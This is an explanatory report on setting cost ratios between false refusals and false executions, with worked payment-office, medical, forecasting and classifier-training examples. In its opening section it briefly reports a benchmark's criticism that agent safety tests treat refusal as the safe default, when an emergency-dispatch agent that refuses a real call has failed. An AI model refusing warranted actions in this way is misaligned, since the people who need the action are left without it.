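# Choosing cost weights for false refusals and false executions, and reporting sensitivity to those weights

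## The two errors and what it means to give each a cost

Cost weights are numbers that state how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Doctors, banks, courts and designers of automated systems all need them, whether or not they write them down, because they have to decide whether to act without knowing for certain whether the case calls for it. Choosing under this kind of uncertainty is the subject of decision theory and an old problem in statistics. When Neyman and Pearson (1933) set out their theory of testing in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, they returned to Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Requiring more votes means that the court convicts fewer innocent people but acquits more guilty ones. They wrote that which of those is worse depends on the punishment, the danger from released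 criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to balance them.

A *false execution* is taking an action that was unwarranted, and a *false refusal* is declining to take one that was warranted.

The main example in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) is a urologist deciding whether to biopsy a man with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Doing the biopsy when the man has no cancer is a false execution, and sending him home without one when he does have cancer is a false refusal. In a bank, the false execution is releasing a fraudulent payment and the false refusal is blocking a customer's genuine one. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) covers the same two errors when a language model controls a robot: the robot can carry out an instruction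 that breaks a safety rule, or refuse one that was clear and permitted.

The cost of a false refusal is easy to forget. In *SentryBench*, Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026) study AI agents that dispatch responders and send out public alerts, and complain that existing safety tests for agents implicitly treat refusing as the safe default. An agent that sends nobody to a real emergency has also failed, possibly with fatal results.

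Whether an action was warranted depends on the facts at the time, not on what the decider knew. Some usage is broader. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts withholding an action as right when its result would be wrong or harmful, and also when the action would be "epistemically unjustified", meaning that the agent lacks grounds for it. The framework below accounts for missing evidence through the probability that the action is warranted, not as an extra state of the world.

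### What "false positive" means depends on the positive call

Most of the literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead of "false refusal" and "false execution." Those terms are clear within a field, but the same error can be a false positive in one field and a false negative in another, because a false positive is a wrong "yes" and fields ask different questions.

| Decision | The positive call | A false positive | Which error that is |
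|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsy | Take the biopsy | A biopsy for a man without cancer | False execution |
| Emergency dispatch | Send responders | A dispatch that nobody needed | False execution |
| Fraud screening | Block the payment | A genuine payment blocked | False refusal |

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between ACT and HOLD, where acting is right if some event is true, and gives false positives and false negatives separate costs. In one example, a fraud system, the event is abuse and acting means blocking, so the false-positive cost is the cost of stopping a legitimate transaction. An analyst who reuses that number as the false-positive cost in a rule for releasing payments, where acting means releasing, would be applying it to the release of a fraudulent payment instead.

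Sometimes neither option looks like inaction. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) deals with donated kidneys, which can either stay in the regular order of allocation or leave it. The paper explicitly defines a false positive as keeping a kidney in the regular order when it should have left. It assigns a cost of 1 to each false positive and a cost of β to each false negative. If staying in order counts as the action, β is the cost of a false refusal divided by the cost of a false execution. The *cost ratio*, w, is the inverse, the cost of a false execution divided by the cost of a false refusal, so a β of 0.5 is a w of 2.

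### Loss matrices, expected cost and calibration

A *loss matrix* is a table with a row for each available action, a column for each possible state of the world, and a cost in every cell. Here is one for a payment office that regards a false execution as twenty times as bad as a false refusal:

| | Request is warranted | Request is unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Costs need not be measured in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Larger cost tables work the same way. The table for Derner's robot covers three actions and four kinds of instruction, with a cost of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 0 for every correct response.

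Elkan adds that in any sensible two-by-two table, the wrong action must cost more than the right one in each state. If this fails in only one state, one of the actions is always best, whatever the probabilities.

The office does not know whether a request is warranted, so it compares the *expected cost* of each action. This is the average of the action's costs across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. Suppose a request has a 90% chance of being warranted. Paying has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. The office should therefore refuse, even though the request is probably warranted. Elkan similarly notes that it can be rational to decline a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

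All of this depends on the 90% being accurate. A source of probabilities has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: out of 200 requests that it puts at 80%, about 160 are warranted. Suppose the requests that the office puts at 90% are actually warranted 98% of the time. Then paying them costs 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 on average and refusing them costs 0.98, so the office has been refusing payments it should have made, even though its loss matrix is sound. Ranking the cases correctly does not fix this. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple family of statistical models, tend to rank cases correctly while giving probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

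The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the action is warranted. In Vickers and colleagues' data, 192 of the 740 men who had a biopsy after a raised PSA had cancer, so the base rate was about 26%. The probability in the expected-cost sum differs from the base rate because it applies to a single case and uses whatever the decider knows about that case.

### Why correct decisions cost zero

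In this framework, the cost of an action is how much worse it is than the best action available in that state. Correct decisions therefore get zeros in the office's table, even though they often have downsides, such as the pain of a justified biopsy.

Elkan's credit card example shows how to get from raw figures to such differences. For a transaction of x dollars, the bank's gains and losses are these:

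| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Refusing a fraudulent transaction brings a gain because it may prevent further fraud and help to catch a criminal, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer. If a $100 transaction is fraudulent, refusing it yields +$20 and approving it yields −$100, so a false execution costs $120, which is the $100 loss plus the forgone $20 gain. If the transaction is legitimate, approving it yields +$2 and refusing it yields −$20, so a false refusal costs $22. The cost ratio is about 5.5. For a $1,000 transaction, the two costs are $1,020 and $40, and the ratio is 25.5. So even within one bank there is no single ratio unless someone averages over transactions or groups them by size.

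The subtraction doesn't change the decision. Within each column, it takes the same amount off both actions, so the difference between their expected costs stays the same. Yamin and colleagues rely on this when they restate reward problems in terms of costs.

Skipping the subtraction can lead to the wrong decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) concerns AI agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. It assigns a raw loss of 0 to acting on a true premise, θ to acting on a false one, and κ to abstaining in either case. Suppose θ is 10 and κ is 2. If the premise is false, even the best action loses 2, so acting adds only 8. If it is true, abstaining adds 2. The cost ratio is therefore 8 to 2, or 4, but without the subtraction it would be 10 to 2, or 5. If the premise has an 81% chance of being true, acting has an average raw loss of 0.19 × 10 = 1.9, against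 2 for abstaining, so the agent should act. A ratio of 4 gives the same decision, because 0.19 × 4 = 0.76 is less than 0.81. But the agent wrongly abstains if the ratio is 5, since 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 is more than 0.81.

Elkan raises an objection that seems to count against this approach. A table published with a well-known set of German credit data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan calls the table erroneous because refusing a loan moves no money, whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. He compares a bank with one customer in each of the four cells, which ends up 4 down, with a bank that lends to four good customers and ends up 4 ahead. The two results differ by 8, but the costs in the table give a difference of only 6.

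The objection is right as a matter of bookkeeping, but the table still works for choosing an action. Lending gains 1 on a good customer and loses 5 on a bad one, while refusing gains 0. The differences from the best action are therefore 5 for lending to a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, as in the table. These differences omit how much there was to gain in the first place, which depends on the mix of customers. An analyst can use them to compare two rules on the same cases, but comparing this year's total with last year's can mislead if the mix has changed.

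### A payment office with two rules

A hypothetical payment office receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are warranted and 100 are not, so the base rate of warranted requests is 90%. The office can follow a lenient rule, A, or a strict rule, B, and a later audit shows what each rule would have done with the same requests.

| | Warranted, paid | False refusals | Unwarranted, refused | False executions | All errors |
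|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (lenient) | 880 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Rule B (strict) | 810 | 90 | 97 | 3 | 93 |

Neither rule makes fewer of both errors. Going from A to B, the office stops seven more unwarranted payments but turns away seventy more people who should have had their money. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, which the table doesn't show. A bigger audit would only make the same counts more precise. A looks better if the seven payments are small and the seventy people miss their rent, but perhaps not if each of the seven payments would have emptied an account.

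Vickers and colleagues raise the same puzzle about diagnostic tests. Suppose a new test has 10% more specificity than the old one (it clears more of the healthy) but 5% less sensitivity (it catches fewer of the sick). They argue that before doctors can decide whether to switch, they have to say how much worse it is to overlook a sick patient than to treat a healthy one. Yamin and colleagues test language models on this point. In one item, a college must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out, and the prompt gives the cost of missing a dropout but not the cost of unnecessary support. The only correct response is to name the missing cost and make no decision.

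Adding up the errors favours rule A, which makes 30 to rule B's 93, but it treats one false execution as exactly as bad as one false refusal. This sets w to 1, which is a choice of weights even if nobody states it. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, also weights the two errors equally, and is 97% for A and 90.7% for B. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the equivalence formally and point out that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing means treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that at two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy.

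The office's own loss matrix assigns a cost of 20 to a false execution and 1 to a false refusal. With these weights, rule A costs 20 × 1 + 10 × 20 = 220 and rule B costs 90 × 1 + 3 × 20 = 150, so B now has the lower total cost on the same error counts.

A change in the base rate can also reverse the order of the two rules. Suppose fraudsters send 2,000 unwarranted requests instead of 100, while the number of genuine ones stays at 900. If each rule still stops the same share of unwarranted requests, A lets 200 through and B lets 60 through. With every error counted as 1, A now makes 220 errors and B makes 150. The weight of 20 produced the same totals, because multiplying the number of unwarranted requests by 20 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying the weight of each false execution by 20. Which rule is better therefore depends on the caseload as well as the weight.

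The wave of fraud would also make the office's probabilities wrong. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, which assumes that genuine and unwarranted requests each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. By that formula, a request that had a 98% probability of being genuine before the wave would have a probability of about 71% after it.

The office now has three questions to answer. The first is how probable it must be that a request is warranted before the office pays. With two actions and a chosen weight w, the answer is w/(1 + w). The second, harder question is where the weight comes from. Somebody could try to measure it from losses and complaints, or simply decide it; Derner writes that the values in the robot's loss matrix "state a preference rather than an estimate". The third is how far the choice between A and B depends on the weight. A wins at a weight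 of 1 and B wins at 20, so the better choice switches somewhere in between, and an office that cannot name its exact weight may still be able to tell which side of that point it is on.

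## How a cost ratio sets the point at which to act

Let a false refusal cost 1 and a false execution cost w, and let p be the probability that the action is warranted. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)w. Refusing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)w < p.

Adding pw to both sides gives w < p(1 + w), and dividing by 1 + w gives the *action threshold*:

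act when p > w/(1 + w).

If p equals the threshold exactly, the two options cost the same and either will do.

| Cost ratio w | What it means | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | A false refusal is nine times as bad | 10% |
| 1 | The two errors are equally bad | 50% |
| 4 | A false execution is four times as bad | 80% |
| 10 | A false execution is ten times as bad | 90.9% |
| 99 | A false execution is 99 times as bad | 99% |

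The payment office's ratio of 20 gives a threshold of 95.2%, so it should refuse a request that has a 90% chance of being warranted. The ratio can also be below 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a recommended threshold of 10%. A surgeon who follows that threshold accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, so w is 1/9.

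High ratios are more demanding than they look when the threshold is written as a percentage. Increasing the ratio from 10 to 99 raises the threshold by only eight percentage points, but it cuts the tolerated chance of a mistaken action from about 9% to 1%. The rule is easier to read in odds: an action should go ahead when the odds that it is warranted are better than w to 1.

This is the standard rule of statistical decision theory, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost given the evidence. Elkan worked out what it means for programs that learn from data. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, apply it to factories, which approve a production process if a quality index reaches a required level, such as 1.33. A factory estimates the index from a sample of perhaps 20 to 50 parts, so the true value may be lower than the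 estimate. Under their rule, the factory approves only if the probability that the true index falls short is at most 1/(1 + w). This is the same action threshold, expressed as a limit on the probability that approval is a mistake. With a normal approximation, the estimate has to exceed the requirement by 0.84 standard errors when w is 4 and by 2.33 when w is 99. If the requirement is 1.33 and the standard error is 0.15, the estimate must reach about 1.46 when w is 4 and 1.68 when w is 99.

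The margin is zero when w is 1, so a factory that approves every process whose estimate reaches 1.33 treats a bad approval as no worse than a needless rejection. By the same formula, a factory that requires the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to reach 1.33 uses a ratio of 19.

### Why only the ratio matters

Costs of 20 and 1 lead to the same decisions as costs of 2,000 and 100, because multiplying both expected costs by 100 doesn't change which one is smaller. Elkan describes this as changing the unit of account, and notes that adding the same constant to every cell of the loss matrix only moves the baseline. These two steps reduce the four numbers in the matrix to two, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs.

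So the office doesn't have to settle whether blocking a genuine payment does $5 or $50 of harm, as long as it can say that releasing a fraudulent one is about twenty times as bad. But if there is a third option with its own cost, the office needs to measure all the costs on a common scale.

### Adding the option to defer

Often the decider can also ask, check or pass the case on. Suppose this *deferral* always costs d, measured in the same units as the two errors. Acting is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p)w < d, which means p > 1 − d/w. Refusing is cheaper than deferring when p < d. Both conditions follow from one rule: pick the better of acting and refusing, then defer if the confidence that this choice is right is below

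1 − (cost of deferring / cost of the error).

The rule comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which deals with pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form, in which a system should decline whenever the expected loss of its prediction reaches the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where each error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2. The system then predicts yes when its estimated probability of yes is above 80%, predicts no when it is below 20%, and declines in between.

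In the payment office, a phone call to the customer might cost half as much as blocking a genuine payment, so d is 0.5. With w at 20, the office should pay when the chance that a request is warranted is above 97.5%, refuse when it is below 50%, and call in between. For the request with a 90% chance, calling costs 0.50 and refusing has an expected cost of 0.90, so the office should call. It should also call about requests between 95.2% and 97.5%, which it would otherwise have paid without checking.

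A call is never worth making if it costs more than w/(1 + w), which is 0.952 here, because the better of paying and refusing never has a higher expected cost than that. It reaches this maximum at the action threshold, where the two options have the same expected cost. When the two errors are equally costly, the limit is 0.5.

The fixed cost d has to include all the consequences of deferring, including any later mistakes. A fixed cost is reasonable if the call resolves the question, but a medical test that is sometimes wrong needs a different calculation.

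### Weights on cases and weights on rates

Many evaluations report error rates instead of counts, and weighting rates is different from weighting cases. In the payment office, the lenient rule A refuses 20 of 900 warranted requests (a rate of 0.022) and pays 10 of 100 unwarranted ones (0.100), for a sum of 0.122. The strict rule B has rates of 0.100 and 0.030, for a sum of 0.130. A does slightly better if the analyst gives the two rates equal weight.

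Adding the two error rates with equal weights counts each false execution nine times as much as each false refusal, because one more false execution adds 1/100 to the sum and one more false refusal adds 1/900. Applying w = 9 to the counts gives 20 + 9 × 10 = 110 for A and 90 + 9 × 3 = 117 for B. Dividing these by 900 gives the original sums, 0.122 and 0.130.

The weight per case is the weight on the rates multiplied by the number of warranted cases per unwarranted case. If the office mistakenly applied its ratio of 20 to the rates, it would treat one fraudulent payment as being as bad as 180 blocked genuine ones.

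The weight per case also changes whenever the mix of cases does. In the wave of fraud described earlier, the office received 2,000 unwarranted requests and 900 warranted ones. Each rule's error rates stayed the same, so the sums are still 0.122 and 0.130 and A still looks better. But equal weights on the rates now give a w of 900/2,000, or 0.45, which makes a fraudulent payment less than half as bad as a blocked genuine one, even though nobody at the office chose that weight.

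Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that with two kinds of case and two actions, costs and group sizes affect the comparison only through the cost ratio multiplied by the ratio of the group sizes. A cost ratio of 20 with one unwarranted request in ten ranks rules the same way as a cost ratio of 2.2 with equal groups. Error rates from an audit are therefore still useful even if the audit had a different mix of cases, because an analyst can combine them with the base rate expected in practice. This only works if costs and group sizes stay separate until the end. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) keeps them separate by sorting measures by how they handle error costs and, on a second axis, how they handle class balance.

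### The weights behind accuracy, Youden's index and F1

Like some other standard measures, accuracy has a built-in cost ratio. Its ratio is 1, which gives a threshold of 50%, also the default in software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this default as "most likely not optimal" for the task at hand.

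Accuracy can also make a poor rule look good. Ferrer recommends dividing a rule's cost by the cost of the best policy that treats every case alike. With w at 1, that policy is to pay everyone, which makes 100 errors. Rule B makes 93, so its accuracy of 90.7% is hardly better than the 90% the office would get without screening. With w at 20, the best uniform policy is to refuse everyone, at a cost of 900, and B's cost of 150 is a sixth of that.

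*Youden's index* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the office, sensitivity is the share of warranted requests that it pays, and specificity is the share of unwarranted requests that it refuses. The index therefore equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which gives 0.878 for A and 0.870 for B. If b is the base rate, the index implies a cost ratio of b/(1 − b), and the threshold formula then gives a threshold of b. Maximising the index means acting whenever a case is more likely than average to be warranted, whatever the errors cost.

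Youden wrote that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this holds only when exactly half of the population has the disease. He compares two groups of 120 people who take the same test, with the same sensitivity and specificity at each of three cut-offs. In the group where 25% are ill, the index gives one missed patient the same weight as three false alarms, and in the group where 75% are ill, it gives one false alarm the same weight as three missed patients. The index is highest at the middle cut-off in both groups. If the two errors are equally bad, the highest cut-off is better in the group with less disease. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

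He accepts that the index makes sense in some settings. When a disease is rare, a positive screening result may mean only a visit to a doctor, so false alarms do little harm. When the disease is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure. The costs then change with the base rate as the index implies, but somebody has to check that they do. In Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian data, 49% of the women had malignant tumours, so the index implies a threshold of 49%. The clinicians consulted about that model gave a range of 5% to 40%.

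The *F1 score* combines precision (the share of positive calls that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity). It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. FP and FN have the same weight in the formula, but the score also depends on TP, so two rules with the same number of errors can score differently. Suppose there are 100 warranted cases. A rule that acts on all of them plus 30 unwarranted ones makes 30 errors and has an F1 of 0.87. A rule that acts on only 70 of them and makes no false executions also makes 30 errors, but its F1 is 0.82. As Ferrer explains, between two systems with the same error cost, F1 is higher for the one that makes more positive calls, right or wrong.

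Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the system can achieve. If acting is the positive call and the best F1 is F, the implied cost ratio of a false execution to a false refusal is F/(2 − F). Because F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, and a false execution can never count for more than a false refusal. If the positive call is "block the payment", a false refusal can never count for more than a false execution.

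The implied ratio also depends on how good the system is. With a best F1 of 0.9, the threshold is 45% and w is 0.82. If a worse model has a best F1 of 0.5, the threshold falls to 25% and w to 0.33. A hospital that switched to the worse model and kept maximising F1 would start treating at lower probabilities, even though the harm of each error had not changed. If a model cannot tell cases apart at all, treating everyone maximises F1. Lipton and colleagues found a practical example in the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject headings. If a system loses the information it needs to recognise a rare heading, maximising F1 separately for each heading leads it to assign that heading often.

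The table below applies each measure to the payment office. In the F1 row, paying counts as the positive call, and A's score is assumed to be the best available.

| Measure | Implied w | Implied threshold | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 50% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| Youden's index | 9 | 90% | 0.878 | 0.870 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 49% | 0.983 | 0.946 |
| Total cost in the office's matrix | 20 | 95.2% | 220 | 150 |

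All three standard measures favour A, but the office's own costs favour B.

Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each of 32 measures was *proper*, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. They found that classification measures such as accuracy and F1 were improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the base rate. They also checked whether each measure had a clear purpose, either purely statistical or properly based on the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure that was improper and also lacked a clear purpose.

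### What the formula takes for granted

The threshold formula requires calibrated probabilities, and calibration matters most when the cost ratio is high. Suppose a system gives each request in a group a 99.5% probability of being warranted, but only 97% of them are. With w at 1, the error makes no difference, because the office should pay either way. With w at 99, the office would pay on the system's estimate, at an average cost of 0.03 × 99 = 2.97, when refusing would cost 0.97. The error would also be hard to notice, because the office would expect one unwarranted request in 200 and get about six.

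Probabilities don't need to be perfectly calibrated, because only errors that move a case across a threshold change a decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* makes this point about its own example, where once a probability is known to be above 80%, it doesn't matter whether it is 88% or 96%. If a system ranks cases well but gives distorted probabilities, Elkan suggests experimenting to find the score cut-off that corresponds to the intended probability. That cut-off may need resetting when the base rate changes.

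The formula also treats each case separately, which assumes that costs add up across cases, and sometimes they don't. Ten fraudulent payments in a week might be an ordinary loss for a small firm, while a hundred might close it, so the hundredth costs far more than the first. Limited capacity causes a similar problem. If a hospital has one free operating theatre, operating on one patient delays another, so the cost of acting depends on who else is waiting.

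F1 also isn't a sum over individual cases, even if the real costs are. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. To maximise F1, a system should call it positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where all the other cases are at 50%, the threshold is about 33%, so the system should call the same case negative.

A single threshold assumes that every case has the same cost ratio, but in Elkan's credit card example the ratio changes with the size of the transaction. With the ratios worked out earlier, the bank should approve a $100 transaction if it is more than about 85% likely to be legitimate, and a $1,000 transaction if it is more than about 96% likely. If the bank used 85% for both, it would approve a $1,000 transaction with a 90% chance of being legitimate. The expected cost of approving it is 0.10 × 1,020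 = $102, compared with 0.90 × 40 = $36 for refusing. The bank at least knows the size of each transaction in advance. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, points to work with Bianca Zadrozny on the harder problem of unknown costs, which have to be estimated for each case along with its probability.

### Whether to build the costs into training

An engineer can apply the cost ratio while training a classifier or afterwards, to the probabilities it produces. Elkan proved that if a learning method normally uses a threshold of 50%, multiplying the number of unwarranted examples in its training data by w moves the threshold to w/(1 + w). But he argued that changing the proportions this way has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

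Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that building the costs into training can do worse than applying them after training. In *weighted training*, they trained image classifiers with errors on one chosen class counting 99 times as much as errors on the others. In *ex post weighting*, they trained the same kind of model without weights, then multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With two classes and a weight of 99 on pneumonia, this turns a 1% probability of pneumonia into 50%, so deciding at 50% after the adjustment is the same as deciding at 1% before it.

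They first used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, and trained a 121-layer neural network for 40 passes through the data. They gave extra weight to four diseases in turn, from pneumonia (0.3% of the training images) to infiltration (10.5%). They also tried weighting every class by the inverse of its frequency, a common remedy for rare classes. They then used a pre-trained vision transformer, another type of neural network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small everyday images. They gave extra weight to the hardest class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They repeated each procedure five times.

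They scored both methods with the weights included. *Weighted loss* penalises a model for giving the true class a low probability, multiplied by the weight of that class, so lower is better. *Classification utility* looks only at the final classifications and gives credit for each correct one according to its weight, so higher is better. These are the averages over five runs:

| Class given extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
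|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

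Ex post weighting had a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons, by 1.4% for infiltration and 27.3% for cats. In every comparison except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. This is surprising because weighted training is designed to minimize this loss directly. For pneumonia, though, the unweighted model did worse than weighted training when it was not adjusted for costs.

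Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two roles of a loss function in training. It determines what a model should output given what it has learned, and how much the loss falls when the model learns more. Weighting gets the output right but can make learning more reduce the loss less. Suppose one X-ray has a 20% probability of pneumonia and another has 60%. Without weighting, the right outputs are 20% and 60%, so the model can lower its loss by telling the X-rays apart. With a weight of 99, they are about 96% and 99%, so telling the X-rays apart barely reduces the loss, and training does little to improve the model's ability to do it. Making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because engineers would normally offset that with smaller training steps.

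This explanation comes from a mathematical model. However, weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so Autor and colleagues allow that weighted training might work better where the classes are very easy to tell apart.

Decisions also improved less than the loss did. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but was unchanged for cardiomegaly and infiltration. All of these tasks had more than two classes. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied a simple choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia, and found effects in the same direction that were too small to matter much economically. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and all its tests of a single favoured class used a ratio of 99. It gives good reason to doubt that costs should be included in training by default, but much weaker evidence that including them would make an ordinary two-action classifier perform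 worse.

Applying the costs after training also makes them easier to change, an advantage that doesn't depend on these experiments. If the payment office lowers its ratio from 20 to 10, it can keep the same model and move the threshold from 95.2% to 90.9%. If it had built the ratio of 20 into training, it would have to retrain the model or undo the old weighting first.

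## Ways of obtaining the weights

So far the payment office's ratio of 20 has been an assumption. To justify it, the office could put a value on each error's consequences, ask people how they would trade one error against the other, or infer the ratio from decisions it already makes. It could also cap one of the errors instead of choosing a ratio.

### Valuing the consequences

The most direct method is to trace what happens after each error and value the results in a single unit, such as money, hours or years of life. If a needless operation shortened patients' lives by an average of 0.02 years and a missed disease shortened them by 0.4, w would be 0.02/0.4, or 1/20.

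Meteorologists have a standard version of this, the *cost-loss model*. A user can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or go unprotected and lose L if it comes. If the probability of bad weather is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so protecting is worthwhile when p is above C/L. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to help each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total, while a wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is therefore 60/600, and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though most of his alarms may then be false.

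C/L is the action threshold, not the cost ratio w. Protecting costs C even when it is warranted, so a false refusal costs only L − C more than the right decision. For the villagers, w is therefore 60/540, or 1/9, and w/(1 + w) gives the 10% threshold again.

Thornes (2002), in *The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts*, considers a British local authority that must decide each night whether to salt its roads. Salting costs £20,000 a night. He puts the loss from leaving the roads unsalted in a frost at £160,000, because he had earlier found that winter road maintenance brings benefits worth about eight times its cost. The authority should therefore salt when the chance of frost is above 12.5%, which makes w 1/7.

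He then applied these figures to the Met Office's forecasts for a site on the M62 motorway in the winter of 1995/96. On the 77 nights when the road surface fell to 5°C or below, the forecasts missed 4 frosts and predicted 6 that did not occur. The misses cost £640,000 and the needless salting £120,000. With £580,000 for the 29 nights of justified salting, the total was £1.34 million, compared with £1.54 million for salting on all 77 nights.

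That saving of £200,000 depends heavily on L. If an unsalted frost cost £200,000 instead of £160,000, the forecasts would save only £40,000, and above £210,000 the authority would do better to ignore them and salt on every cold night. Thornes calls his figures illustrative. The price of salt and drivers is in the accounts, but L is harder to estimate because it has to cover crashes, delays and compensation claims that he says could run to millions of pounds.

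The method's main weakness is that the more serious error is usually harder to price. Stewart, Pielke and Nath (2001), in *Understanding user decision making and value of improved precipitation forecasts*, set out requirements for credibly estimating the value of a better forecast. They tried to meet these requirements in a case study of surface transport in the northeastern United States, but reported that they had failed.

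Using money values also assumes that a loss twice as large is exactly twice as bad. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example where this assumption matters. One freezing day is expected in a month of daily forecasts, and protection costs a tenth of the loss from an unprotected freeze. A user who wants to minimise the average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of the days that don't freeze, but a user who wants to limit the loss in an unusually bad month should accept them on about 23%. By Stephenson's formula, this change has the same effect as treating an unprotected freeze as 27 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9 times.

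### When a false alarm also causes misses

The cost-loss model assigns the same C to every false alarm, but in the fable the villagers stop coming after repeated false alarms. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, mention a real case in which the general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig was off during the 2010 blowout, which killed 11 workers, to keep false alarms from waking people at 3 a.m.

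Roulston and Smith build this effect into the model. A forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of bad weather is above some threshold t, and users act on only a share q of the warnings. Suppose that the forecasts are calibrated and that all probabilities from 0 to 1 come up equally often. The share of warnings that turn out to be false is then (1 − t)/2, so a higher threshold means fewer false alarms, and users should take the warnings more seriously. In the simplest version q equals t, so that users heed 10% of warnings if the threshold is 10% and 60% if it is 60%. Writing c for C/L, the average cost per forecast, as a fraction of L, is

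1/2 + tc(1 − t) − t(1 − t²)/2.

The 1/2 is the loss if nobody ever protects, the middle term is the cost of protecting, and the last term is the loss that protection avoids. When c is very small, the average cost is lowest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%. For the villagers, with c at 0.1, the best threshold is about 59%, compared with 10% in the ordinary model. Raising the threshold from 10% to 59% lowers the average cost from 0.46 to 0.33 of L. If the villagers heeded every warning, the average cost at a 10% threshold would be 0.095 of L, so most of the cost added by their distrust remains even at the best threshold.

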